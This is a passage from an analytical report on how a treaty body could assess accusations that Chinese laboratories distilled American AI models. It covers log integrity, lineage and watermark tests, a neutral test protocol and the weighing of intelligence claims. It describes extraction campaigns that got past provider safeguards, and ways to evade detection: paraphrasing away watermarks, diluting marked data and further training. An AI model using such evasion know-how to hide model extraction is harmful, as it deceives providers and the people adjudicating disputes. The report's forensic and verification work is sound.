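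Safeguards also affect how much a distiller gains from each exchange. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests a 90% to 99% reduction in the data distillers harvest. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. A thousand exchanges could therefore yield far more reasoning under the old safeguards than under the new. A treaty threshold would work better if it counted the outputs a laboratory actually received, excluding repeated text.

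An accuser should also break its total down by purpose, since the logs show what kind of work the laboratory requested. In some early exchanges, for example, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers. A grade might be a single number that shapes how the student model is rewarded, so a token count would understate its value.

### Logs kept by an interested party

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported export controls on China. It also keeps the logs on its own systems, where it could in principle edit them. Assessors have reason to want safeguards even if they do not suspect fraud, because an honest analyst who already believes that Moonshot is guilty may attribute doubtful requests to it.

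The simplest safeguard is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a different code. A provider could calculate the hash of each day's logs and deposit it with the treaty body that night. If a dispute arose a year later, the assessors could recalculate the hash from the logs they received and check whether it matched the deposited one. Khilar used a similar procedure for part of the timing study, recording a hash of the predictions before testing them on real traffic.

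A hash proves that a log has not changed since the provider deposited the hash, but a provider could invent or omit requests and hash the false log the same evening. The provider also has to deposit hashes routinely, because a hash from the week of the accusation would not rule out earlier changes to the log. Daily hashes from before any dispute would force a dishonest provider to plan its fabrication months ahead.

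Independent sampling can expose some problems that hashes cannot. After the provider has deposited its hashes, the assessors choose records at random and check each against a source that the provider does not control, such as a payment company or the registered account holder. If 5% of the records were false and the checks always exposed them, a random sample of 100 would include at least one false record more than 99% of the time. If only 1% were false, the assessors would need about 300 records for a 95% chance. They should also sample from accounts that the provider did not accuse. If a tenth of those accounts shared the pattern that supposedly identifies Moonshot, the pattern would prove very little, and the assessors would not have learned this from the evidence the provider selected.

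Matching records from a second company would be stronger evidence still, because faking them would require both companies to take part. Anthropic says that proxy networks spread their traffic across its own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so the cloud companies may have records of some of the same campaigns. The September report also alleges that Zhipu collected answers from another American laboratory's model and had Claude grade them. If that is right, the same answers should appear in both companies' logs, as output in one and as text to be graded in the other. Assessors could compare the logs without relying on either company's opinion.

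The second company's evidence is independent only if its search did not start from the first company's list. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. If a company searches its logs for addresses Anthropic supplied and reports suspicious traffic from them, its report is not fully independent of Anthropic's. The US agencies' account of these campaigns may have the same problem. The two companies could avoid it by hashing their logs before exchanging any information. Two American laboratories also share an interest in accusing a Chinese rival, so a payment company's records might persuade Beijing more.

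All of this requires outsiders to see records that include other people's conversations. Anthropic says the requests Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of users. Handing such logs to the accused state would expose people who have no part in the dispute, and might show a government what its own citizens had asked a foreign model. Providers can reduce the exposure by hashing each record, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To prove that one record belonged to a log of a million, the provider would have to reveal that record and about 20 hashes, but no other records. It should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a short message and check the guess against its hash.

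Privacy still conflicts with a fair test of the evidence. Moonshot's best defence might be that a network's traffic came from thousands of unrelated people, but the proof would be in conversations that the provider has to protect. The treaty could let neutral examiners read the full text at the provider's premises. They would sort a random sample by apparent customer and purpose, without knowing which requests the provider had attributed to Moonshot. Both states would then see how often the examiners agreed with the provider.

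## Testing how the accused model behaves

Because a provider's logs rarely prove that another model was trained on its outputs, an accuser usually has to examine the student model. It can often do so without the laboratory's help, because many Chinese developers sell access to their models or publish them for download. In a behavioural test, the tester questions the model and infers its origin from the answers alone. Some of these tests are little better than anecdotes. Others have measured error rates, but several of those detect something other than distillation.

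### Models that give the wrong name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer got this answer in five of eight tries, according to a post on X that TechCrunch quoted. Anyone can repeat the test in a minute, which is partly why it comes up so often in public arguments about distillation.

A model's statement about who built it is the weakest evidence of distillation. A language model can reliably identify its developer only if its training text or instructions contain that information. Otherwise it gives the most probable answer, which may be ChatGPT because many conversations posted online since late 2022 call the assistant by that name. In December 2023, Google's Gemini told users who asked in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. That was poor evidence that Google had distilled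 Baidu's model, and DeepSeek V3's claim to be ChatGPT is poor evidence against DeepSeek for the same reason.

No one seems to have measured how often models trained without distillation fail this test, so assessors could not calculate a likelihood ratio for it. A laboratory that did distill can pass easily by searching its saved answers for "ChatGPT" and deleting the matches before training. The test mostly detects careless data cleaning, whether the data came from distillation or from web pages.

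### Recognising a model by its style

In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, tried a more systematic comparison. It trained three classifiers to recognise the writing of four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. The system assigned a text to a family only if all three classifiers agreed, and its false-positive rate on new texts from those families was 0.04%. When Copyleaks tested it on texts by DeepSeek-R1, a model whose writing was not in the training data, the system assigned 74.2% of them to OpenAI.

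The 0.04% figure measures how often the system confuses four families it already knows, so it does not apply to DeepSeek. Assessors would need to know how often an innocent model from outside those families happens to write like OpenAI's, and Copyleaks tested too few models from outside them to estimate this. One was Microsoft's Phi-4, and the classifiers could not agree on a family for 99.3% of its texts. But Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 describes GPT-4 as its teacher, so the system seems to have missed a model that did learn from OpenAI's outputs.

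Distillation tends to make a student write more like its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained classifiers to tell a teacher's responses from its student's, and found that distillation made the two harder to tell apart, though the classifiers could still do it. The study warns that a classifier that sees only the responses may be detecting style or length. A model can easily acquire both without distillation. If a laboratory pays people to write long answers with headings and bullet points and trains a model on them, the model's answers will look like ChatGPT's, even if no one there has used ChatGPT.

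### Tests of lineage

Researchers have developed stronger tests of whether one model descends from another. One, proposed by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena in 2025, gives the source model and the suspect the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. It then compares this rate with how often the source agrees with unrelated control models. For example, if the source agrees with the suspect 70% of the time and with every control about 50% of the time, the test classifies the two as related.

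In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 176 models from 16 families. The test found 146 of 160 true descendants (91.25%) and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Dividing 0.9125 by 1/2,400 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,190, which would be very strong evidence. But one error is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 5.6 errors in 2,400, or 0.23%, which would cut the likelihood ratio to about 390.

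Even 390 may be too high. The 2,400 pairs appear to come from comparing each of the 160 descendants with the original models of the 15 other families. A model with unusual habits could match several of them by mistake, so the pairs provide less information than 2,400 independent tests would. When the errors are counted by model, the test wrongly linked one of the 160 descendants, and the upper limit for that rate is 3.4%. Assessors should use this higher figure when an accuser has compared a suspect with many possible sources and reports only the match.

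*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might compare two exam papers. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and keeps 40 that the source model answers wrongly but consistently and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. It then asks the suspect model each one several times, with the options in different orders. In one example, an instruction-tuned version of the source gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model did so on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

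The study compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 88. The older test by Nikolić and his co-authors identified 19.4%, which gives a ratio of about 19. In the other trial, its ratio was about 2,190.

Much of the difference seems to come from the format of the prompts. Many of the suspect models used a chat format, while some of the source models received plain text. When the researchers sent plain text to every model, the older test became competitive again. An accused company's model will usually sit behind a chat interface, possibly with hidden instructions, so an error rate measured on downloaded models would not apply to it. Testers would have to measure the rate again through the same kind of interface.

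#### Weights or outputs

All 160 descendants that Li and colleagues used started from another model's published weights (its parameters) and then received further training. A distilled student, by contrast, can start from its own developer's weights and learn only from the teacher's text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of ChatGPT or Claude, and the accusations against the six Chinese companies do not depend on anyone having obtained them.

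Some models get their starting weights from one model and their training data from another. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. A lineage test that linked this model to Qwen would be correct but would not show whether it was trained on R1's outputs. Stemma's benchmark includes some distilled models, but the 87.8% figure combines them with fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones, so it does not show how well the method detects training on outputs. Zhang and colleagues also advise against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

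Relatedness also does not show which model came first. As Li and colleagues point out, most of these comparisons give the same score when the two models are swapped. If Claude and a Chinese model matched, Washington and Beijing could each cite the result against the other. Release dates would sometimes establish the order. Li and colleagues' own method can determine which model was derived from the other, but it requires the weights of both models and of a third from the same family, and rival companies' models do not normally share a family.

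*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit false accusations without control models. A language model memorizes the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an independent model should not show the same pattern. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and detected the original's training order in nearly all of them. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. These models too were built from the original's weights. To use the test, OpenAI would have to show assessors some of ChatGPT's training examples and their order, which it would probably refuse to do.

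A lineage test can still help in a distillation case by identifying the base model the accused laboratory started from. Testers could then train that base without the teacher's outputs and use the result as a control.

### Why a watermark can pass to the student

The tests that come closest to detecting training on another model's outputs look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the provider puts into its model's answers. Suppose a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, depending on the preceding words. Someone who writes without the key will use favoured words about 25% of the time. The provider adjusts its model to pick them 35% of the time, choosing "begin" over "start" where either would do.

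In those answers, "begin" appears in those places more often than the meaning requires. Training raises the probability of whatever word the teacher used, so a student trained on the answers picks up a weaker version of the same preference. Suppose the student uses favoured words 27% of the time, when chance would give 25%. In 1,000 tokens, that is about 270 favoured words instead of 250, and ordinary variation could easily produce the difference. In 20,000 tokens, it is 5,400 instead of 5,000. If the choices were independent, an innocent model would produce an excess that large less than once in ten billion tries. A faint trace can therefore become strong evidence if the testers collect enough text.

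The distiller cannot see the pattern without the key, so it cannot pick out the affected words and change them. The provider must have watermarked its answers before sending them. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Every campaign dated in its September report had ended by July, so the watermark cannot help to prove them.

### A watermark inside the teacher's weights

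te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The researchers secretly chose three experts and trained them to favour a fixed list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. To test a text, the provider runs it through the watermarked model to see where the three experts would have been active. It then counts the favoured words at those points and compares the count with what an unmarked copy of the model would have produced.

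The designers mainly had stolen weights in mind, but they also tested distillation. They had each of two watermarked teachers continue 40,000 short passages, then trained a student on each teacher's output. Both students were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has a different design from the teachers. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the test flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. It flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from control students, which were trained in the same way on the same passages, but with continuations from unmarked copies of the teachers. Since the watermark was almost the only difference in training, the gap can hardly be due to style or subject matter.

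The researchers also set the threshold with unusual care. They scored four kinds of innocent text: the unmarked model's own writing, human writing, writing by another model family, and writing by an innocent fine-tuned version of the same model. For each kind, they found the threshold that would flag 1% of texts, then used the highest of the four. A threshold based only on the unmarked model's writing would have flagged 4.7% of human texts for one teacher, rather than the intended 1%.

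These rates describe single texts of about 300 tokens, but assessors need to judge a whole model. If testers collected 100 texts, they would expect about 80 flags from a guilty student and one or two from an innocent one. The texts are not independent, because one model wrote them all and its habits might happen to match the secret list. When the researchers made innocent models always choose their most probable word, the share of flagged texts rose to about 5%. Even then, an innocent model would have about five flags in a hundred, far fewer than the 80 expected from a guilty student.

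The experiment's scope is a weaker point, since it used only two teachers and one type of student, which trained only on watermarked text. When another model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the test detected only 57% and 35% of them. A laboratory might therefore remove much of the watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them, as long as it used a different model to rewrite them. Zhipu, which allegedly had Claude clean up captured reasoning, would have received newly watermarked text if Claude had been watermarking its output at the time.

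### Ranking the real key among decoys

An older test looks in the student's own writing for an excess of words the watermark favours, but that excess is often too small to detect. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, found in *Watermark Basins* that training on watermarked text also pushes the student's parameters in a direction specific to the secret key, and that a tester can detect this push from the student's answers.

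Software can calculate how the parameters of a small, innocent model would have to change to make it more likely to write a given set of answers. The testers calculate this change for about 1,900 of the suspect's answers, then for the teacher's answers under the real watermark key and under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used with customers. They subtract the changes that answers from ordinary, unwatermarked models also cause, then rank all 1,000 keys by how closely each one's remaining change matches the suspect's.

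If the suspect model never learned from the teacher's watermarked text, the real key is no more relevant to its output than the 999 decoys, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The key's rank gives a p-value, the probability that it would rank at least this high if the model were innocent. If four decoys beat the real key, it ranks fifth and the p-value is 5 in 1,000. The calculation does not depend on how innocent models usually write.

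Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 types. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test found 79% of them when the watermark depended on only one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 790 in the first case and 450 in the second. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it is still 21% as likely for a guilty model as for an innocent one in the first case and 55% as likely in the second.

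#### Where the test fails

The students had learned mathematics from the teacher, and the testers questioned them on mathematics. When they moved to other subjects the test lost its power. This table gives the share of students each test found at a 1% false-positive rate, for the watermark that reads one preceding token:

| Questions put to the student | Decoy-key test | Older test |
|---|---|---|
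| The same collection of maths problems used in distillation | 100% | 49% |
| Competition maths | 74% | 49% |
| School arithmetic | 14% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |

An accuser has to know roughly what the accused laboratory collected, and can learn this from the provider's logs. If Anthropic alleges that MiniMax sought programming ability, the testers should ask MiniMax's model programming questions.

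Dilution is a more serious problem. The test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the students' training examples came from watermarked answers, but it detected over 90% of the students when three quarters did. It would almost certainly have missed the DeepSeek exchanges alleged in Anthropic's February report, which would make up perhaps 1.5% of a post-training set.

Later training can also hide the mark. After the students trained further on ordinary reasoning examples, the test detected only 1% of them, down from 100%. Reinforcement learning left the mark readable. Laboratories usually train in several stages, so one that had distilled might pass the test without trying to evade it. The mark does survive in the parameters, and a test that read these directly and used the students' actual training texts still detected 82% of the students. Many Chinese models can be downloaded,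 and the provider's logs may contain the answers the laboratory trained on, so an accuser could sometimes come close to those conditions. But the largest student in the study had 8.2 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion.

The guarantee against false accusations holds on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but a provider serves its customers under only one or a few. The researchers checked each of their 1,000 keys against 43 innocent models, at a threshold that should flag 5%. The typical key flagged 4.3%, but one in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged roughly a quarter. Chance alone would bring the worst of 1,000 keys to only about 13.5%. With the worst key, a positive result at that threshold would have a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with the 18 implied by the advertised rate. The remedy is to try the provider's key on innocent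 models first and discard the result if the key flags too many.

### Testing many models

An accuser rarely tests just one model. Suppose investigators test 20 innocent models at the 5% level. Each has a 95% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The investigators therefore have about a 64% chance of accusing at least one innocent developer. If they published only a failed test, it would appear to have a 5% error rate.

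In a dispute like the present one, testing four versions of each of the six accused companies' models against three American teachers takes 72 tests. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 97.5%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.25%, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%.

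The correction also determines how many decoys the testers need. With 1,000 keys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, which is low enough for at most 50 tests. For 72 tests, they would need 1,440 keys. Chang and colleagues report that each key takes about 27 minutes of computing on one graphics chip, so 1,440 keys would take about 650 hours, which is feasible for a treaty body.

An accuser might try ten sets of questions, or wait for a new version of the suspect model, and submit only the result that supports its allegation. Assessors cannot correct for attempts they don't know about, so the accuser has to register each test before running it.

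### Innocent explanations for a match

Even a genuine match may have an innocent cause. The most common is that the developer collected web pages where people had posted another model's answers. DeepSeek has given this explanation for its own model. It easily accounts for a model calling itself ChatGPT, and accounts fairly well for a similar style.

Accidental exposure is a less convincing explanation for a watermark. Published answers carry the mark, so a model trained on them could pick it up. But the decoy-key test detects the mark only when it is present in a large share of the training examples, and the web mixes a few of Claude's answers with far more other text. The insensitivity that lets small distillers escape detection therefore also protects developers who trained on Claude's text by accident. This is an inference from experiments on small training sets and needs testing on pretraining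 data. The protection would also disappear if a developer trained heavily on a public collection of Claude's answers uploaded by someone else.

Shared training data can make two models alike even if neither learned from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the entire training corpus of OLMo 2, an open American model, for a standard set of mathematics competition problems. Of the 346 problems long enough to check, 183 had a run of 15 words that appeared in the corpus, mostly in specialised mathematical material. Two laboratories that used the same collections would have trained their models on many of the same problems, and perhaps the same wrong solutions. This is a particular difficulty for Stemma, which looks for shared mistakes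 on a public test and by default checks how unusual they are against a single unrelated model.

A developer may also have had permission, or may have bought the material from someone else. Microsoft had access to GPT-4 as OpenAI's partner, and DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows others to distil it. If R1 had itself learned from an OpenAI model, a company that lawfully distilled R1 might end up with a model that indirectly picked up some of the OpenAI model's habits. Neither watermark study reports how much of a mark survives a second generation. A laboratory might also buy "synthetic reasoning data" from a vendor that never mentioned Claude. A watermark match would then correctly show that the laboratory had trained on Claude's outputs, but not that it had sent the requests.

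The provider could rule out several of these explanations by changing watermark keys. If Anthropic suspected that a network of accounts worked for Moonshot, it could quietly serve that network under a key that no other customer receives. If Moonshot's next model matched that key, the web at large, shared data and other customers' purchases could no longer explain the match. The match would connect the training to particular accounts, which neither the logs nor an ordinary watermark can do. Moonshot could still reply that the network belonged to a vendor. The method would also work only if the network's answers made up a large part of the training data, so a laboratory that spread its requests over many networks would weaken the evidence from each key.

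### A test protocol

The treaty could fix a procedure before any dispute. A workable version would have six steps:

1. **Registration.** The accuser names the teacher, the suspect version, the subject to be tested, the method and the threshold. It also deposits a hash of the secret key. Without the hash, an accuser could score 1,000 keys and then claim that the winner was the real one.
2. **Neutral testers.** The treaty body appoints people from states outside the dispute, who run the analysis on computers that neither party controls.
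3. **Secret questions.** The testers write the questions and deposit a hash of them before they contact the suspect model. They buy access through ordinary accounts, so that the company cannot recognise them and substitute another model. The treaty would have to authorise this, because disguised access is part of what the accusers complain about.
4. **A blind line-up.** The provider supplies answers under the real key and the decoys, labelled only with numbers. The testers deposit their ranking before the provider reveals which key is real.
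5. **Control models.** The testers run the same procedure on models that cannot be guilty and on students they have distilled themselves, again without knowing which is which.
6. **Full reporting.** The testers publish every registered result, including the failures, and correct the threshold for the number of tests.

The key-ranking test suits this arrangement because the provider can hand over text without handing over its model. With the watermark designed by te Lintelo and colleagues, the testers would need both the marked and unmarked versions of the model, and they would probably have to work on the provider's premises. The provider might still cheat at the fourth step by generating the real key's answers differently, for instance with a newer version of the teacher. Testers could guard against this by choosing a random sample of the numbered keys and watching the provider regenerate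 the answers for them.

The control models should come from both countries. If they were all American, a feature common to Chinese models, such as a large share of Chinese text in training, could be mistaken for evidence of distillation. The safest controls are models released before the teacher, because they cannot have learned from it. Each side might propose some of the controls. For a watermark test, the testers could add student models distilled from an unwatermarked copy of the same teacher, as te Lintelo and colleagues recommend.

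Controls alone cannot establish a very low false-positive rate. If 60 innocent models all pass, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent innocent models, and developers have not trained that many. Controls can expose a bad key or a faulty method, but a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 has to be based on the decoys.

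The accused state should be able to repeat the test, so it will eventually learn the watermark key. Anyone with the key can look for the watermark in a set of training data and remove the marked examples. The provider should therefore change keys regularly and reveal only retired ones. The testers should also hold back half of their questions so that the accused state's experts can repeat the test on questions the laboratory has never seen.

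## Weighing intelligence that cannot be fully disclosed

Neutral testers can repeat a behavioural test but usually not an intelligence agency's work. An agency that publishes an intercepted message reveals which channel it was listening to, and one that quotes an informant may get that person arrested. Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusions and withhold the material behind them. They did so in the joint advisory of September 2026, the most detailed official accusation of distillation so far. Assessors would probably begin with that advisory.

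### What the agencies allege

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a separate campaign for each of the six companies. The entry for Z.AI follows Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Train R1 and V3 |
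| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Train Kimi-K3 on Fable 5 data and Kimi-K2 on GPT-4o data |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Improve coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and Claude Code | Improve the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | nine Claude and GPT models | Improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4 |
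| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Develop step-by-step reasoning |

In these passages and the summary, the agencies use the word "likely" only for claims about what the Chinese government knew. They state all their claims about the companies as fact, including the claim that the companies trained on the outputs. For example, they write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", but do not explain how they know what Moonshot did with the data. They also do not quote a sample exchange or say whether their information came from providers, intercepts or informants.

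The agencies also infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development work. The only scale they give for the six companies together is billions of tokens across millions of requests since late 2024. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's count for DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026 would alone come to 24 billion, so the official figure is too vague to support a judgement about whether distillation was central. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, calls the amount of capability that distillation transfers unclear and disputed. The agencies had at least as much reason to hedge the claim about the "core" as the claim about the government.

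The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that the low reported cost of R1 had set off a debate over whether China had found a better way to build models. But DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the agencies cite, states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The criticism therefore applies more to how commentators used the number than to what DeepSeek wrote.

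### How much of it is new

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies describe prompts that made a model narrate its reasoning, and say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Some of this detail had already appeared in Anthropic's accusations of February 2026, so assessors would have to ask whether the agencies checked it or copied it.

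Other details seem to come from elsewhere. StepFun is not among the laboratories that Anthropic accused in February or September. Yet the agencies say it pooled employee accounts and spread sessions across them, and Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, adds that this helped it increase its daily spending. A single provider would see only its own part of that spending. The agencies may have combined several providers' records or had a source inside StepFun. Such a source would be much better evidence of what the company did with the outputs.

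According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would be valuable evidence because neutral testers could check them. But the agencies do not mention a watermark in their passages on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or StepFun, and Claude's watermark dates only from August, so it cannot be the one Bessent meant. The Jamestown Foundation sees support for his claim in a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude. A model that gives the wrong name is weak evidence of distillation and no evidence of a watermark. Assessors should ask the Treasury which provider's watermark it found, and how often the test flags models not trained on that provider's outputs.

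News reports are an unreliable substitute for the document. Paganini attributes the 24-hour switch to Moonshot, while SecureWorld and Anthropic attribute it to MiniMax. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies describe a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct, although the two passages that use "likely" mention only awareness and knowledge.

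The agencies also wrote for providers rather than a tribunal. They advise providers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false suspicion would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. But that mistake does far less harm than wrongly finding a state in breach of a treaty, so evidence that justifies altering a customer's answers may be far too weak to support a finding of breach.

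### Teachers that came after their student

GPT-5 and at least one other of DeepSeek's 12 alleged teachers came out after the original R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, then updated both. This table compares the date each listed American model was announced with the date of the next version of V3 or R1.

| Listed teacher | Announced | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
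| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
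| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has not released models under those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) or GPT-4o mini (July 2024) for the first, and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) for the second.

Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the "Mini" existed when DeepSeek released the original R1. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after what could reasonably be called mid-2025. Sonnet 4.5 is the worst case, released more than eight months after R1.

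This could be a substantive error. The agencies may have had evidence that DeepSeek queried all 12 models at various times, and then claimed a purpose for all of them that fits only some. If so, they inferred from the access that DeepSeek had used the models for training, which is the step assessors most need to see proved. The unqualified statements about the other companies would also deserve less trust.

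The agencies may instead have used "R1" and "V3" loosely to cover every later version. They seem to have done this with MiniMax. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and M2.1 followed in December. If the agencies did the same with DeepSeek, Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train V3.2. But their dates would still be wrong, because the campaign would have had to continue into late 2025. Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to versions of V3, since DeepSeek did not update R1 again that year.

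The loose reading seems more likely, because the agencies were careless with names elsewhere. Their list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, Google's nickname for the same model. A treaty body still could not base a finding on what the accuser probably meant. DeepSeek would need to know which version it had to defend before it could produce the right training records.

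Assessors should therefore ask the agencies to date the extraction from each model and name the student version it was used to train. The advisory is marked version 1.0, so the agencies could easily issue a correction. If they can supply the dates promptly, the mistake was probably in the drafting. If they cannot, they may never have had evidence linking particular outputs to particular models.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

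American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015. It assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven expressions:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
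| Almost certain | 95–99% |

If the agencies used this scale, they put the chance that the Chinese government knew at between 55% and 80%. They may not have used it, because the directive binds the intelligence community, which includes the NSA and part of the FBI but not CISA, and a cybersecurity advisory is not an ordinary intelligence assessment. Assessors would have to ask the agencies whether they used it.

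Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the next toss has a roughly even chance of landing heads. An analyst with one plausible but untested informant might call an event very likely with low confidence. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

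A treaty body has to set its own standard of proof, because the scale analysts use to rate likelihood does not provide one. If the body upheld every accusation that analysts marked "likely", between 20 and 45 of every 100 findings would be wrong, even if the analysts used the scale perfectly.

If the NSA reports a 70% chance that a laboratory trained on Claude's outputs, assessors who have not seen the underlying evidence cannot adopt that figure as their own. They have to consider how often such reports have been right and whether the agency had reason to publish this one. Analysts also write without hearing from the accused and have to give their best judgement even when the evidence is thin, whereas a treaty body can decline to make a finding.

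Agencies with access to much the same material can also disagree. In a 2021 review of the origin of COVID-19, four American agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned, with low confidence, towards natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI leaned, with moderate confidence, towards a laboratory incident. A treaty body that had deferred to US intelligence would have had to choose between these assessments.

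A judgement made with high confidence can still be wrong. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The American survey team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no effort to restart the nuclear programme.

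### The forged letters from Niger

As part of the US case against Iraq, the State Department publicly accused the country in December 2002 of trying to obtain uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' nuclear activities, asked for the evidence. The United States handed over copies of the documents on 4 February 2003, but said it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims.

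The documents described an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The IAEA compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March 2003, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the allegation was unfounded.

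The IAEA checked the Niger letters in about a month without secret sources of its own, but it could do so only because it had the letters themselves. A summary stating that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger would have contained no signature or date to compare. The list of DeepSeek's teacher models can be checked in the same way because the agencies named specific models.

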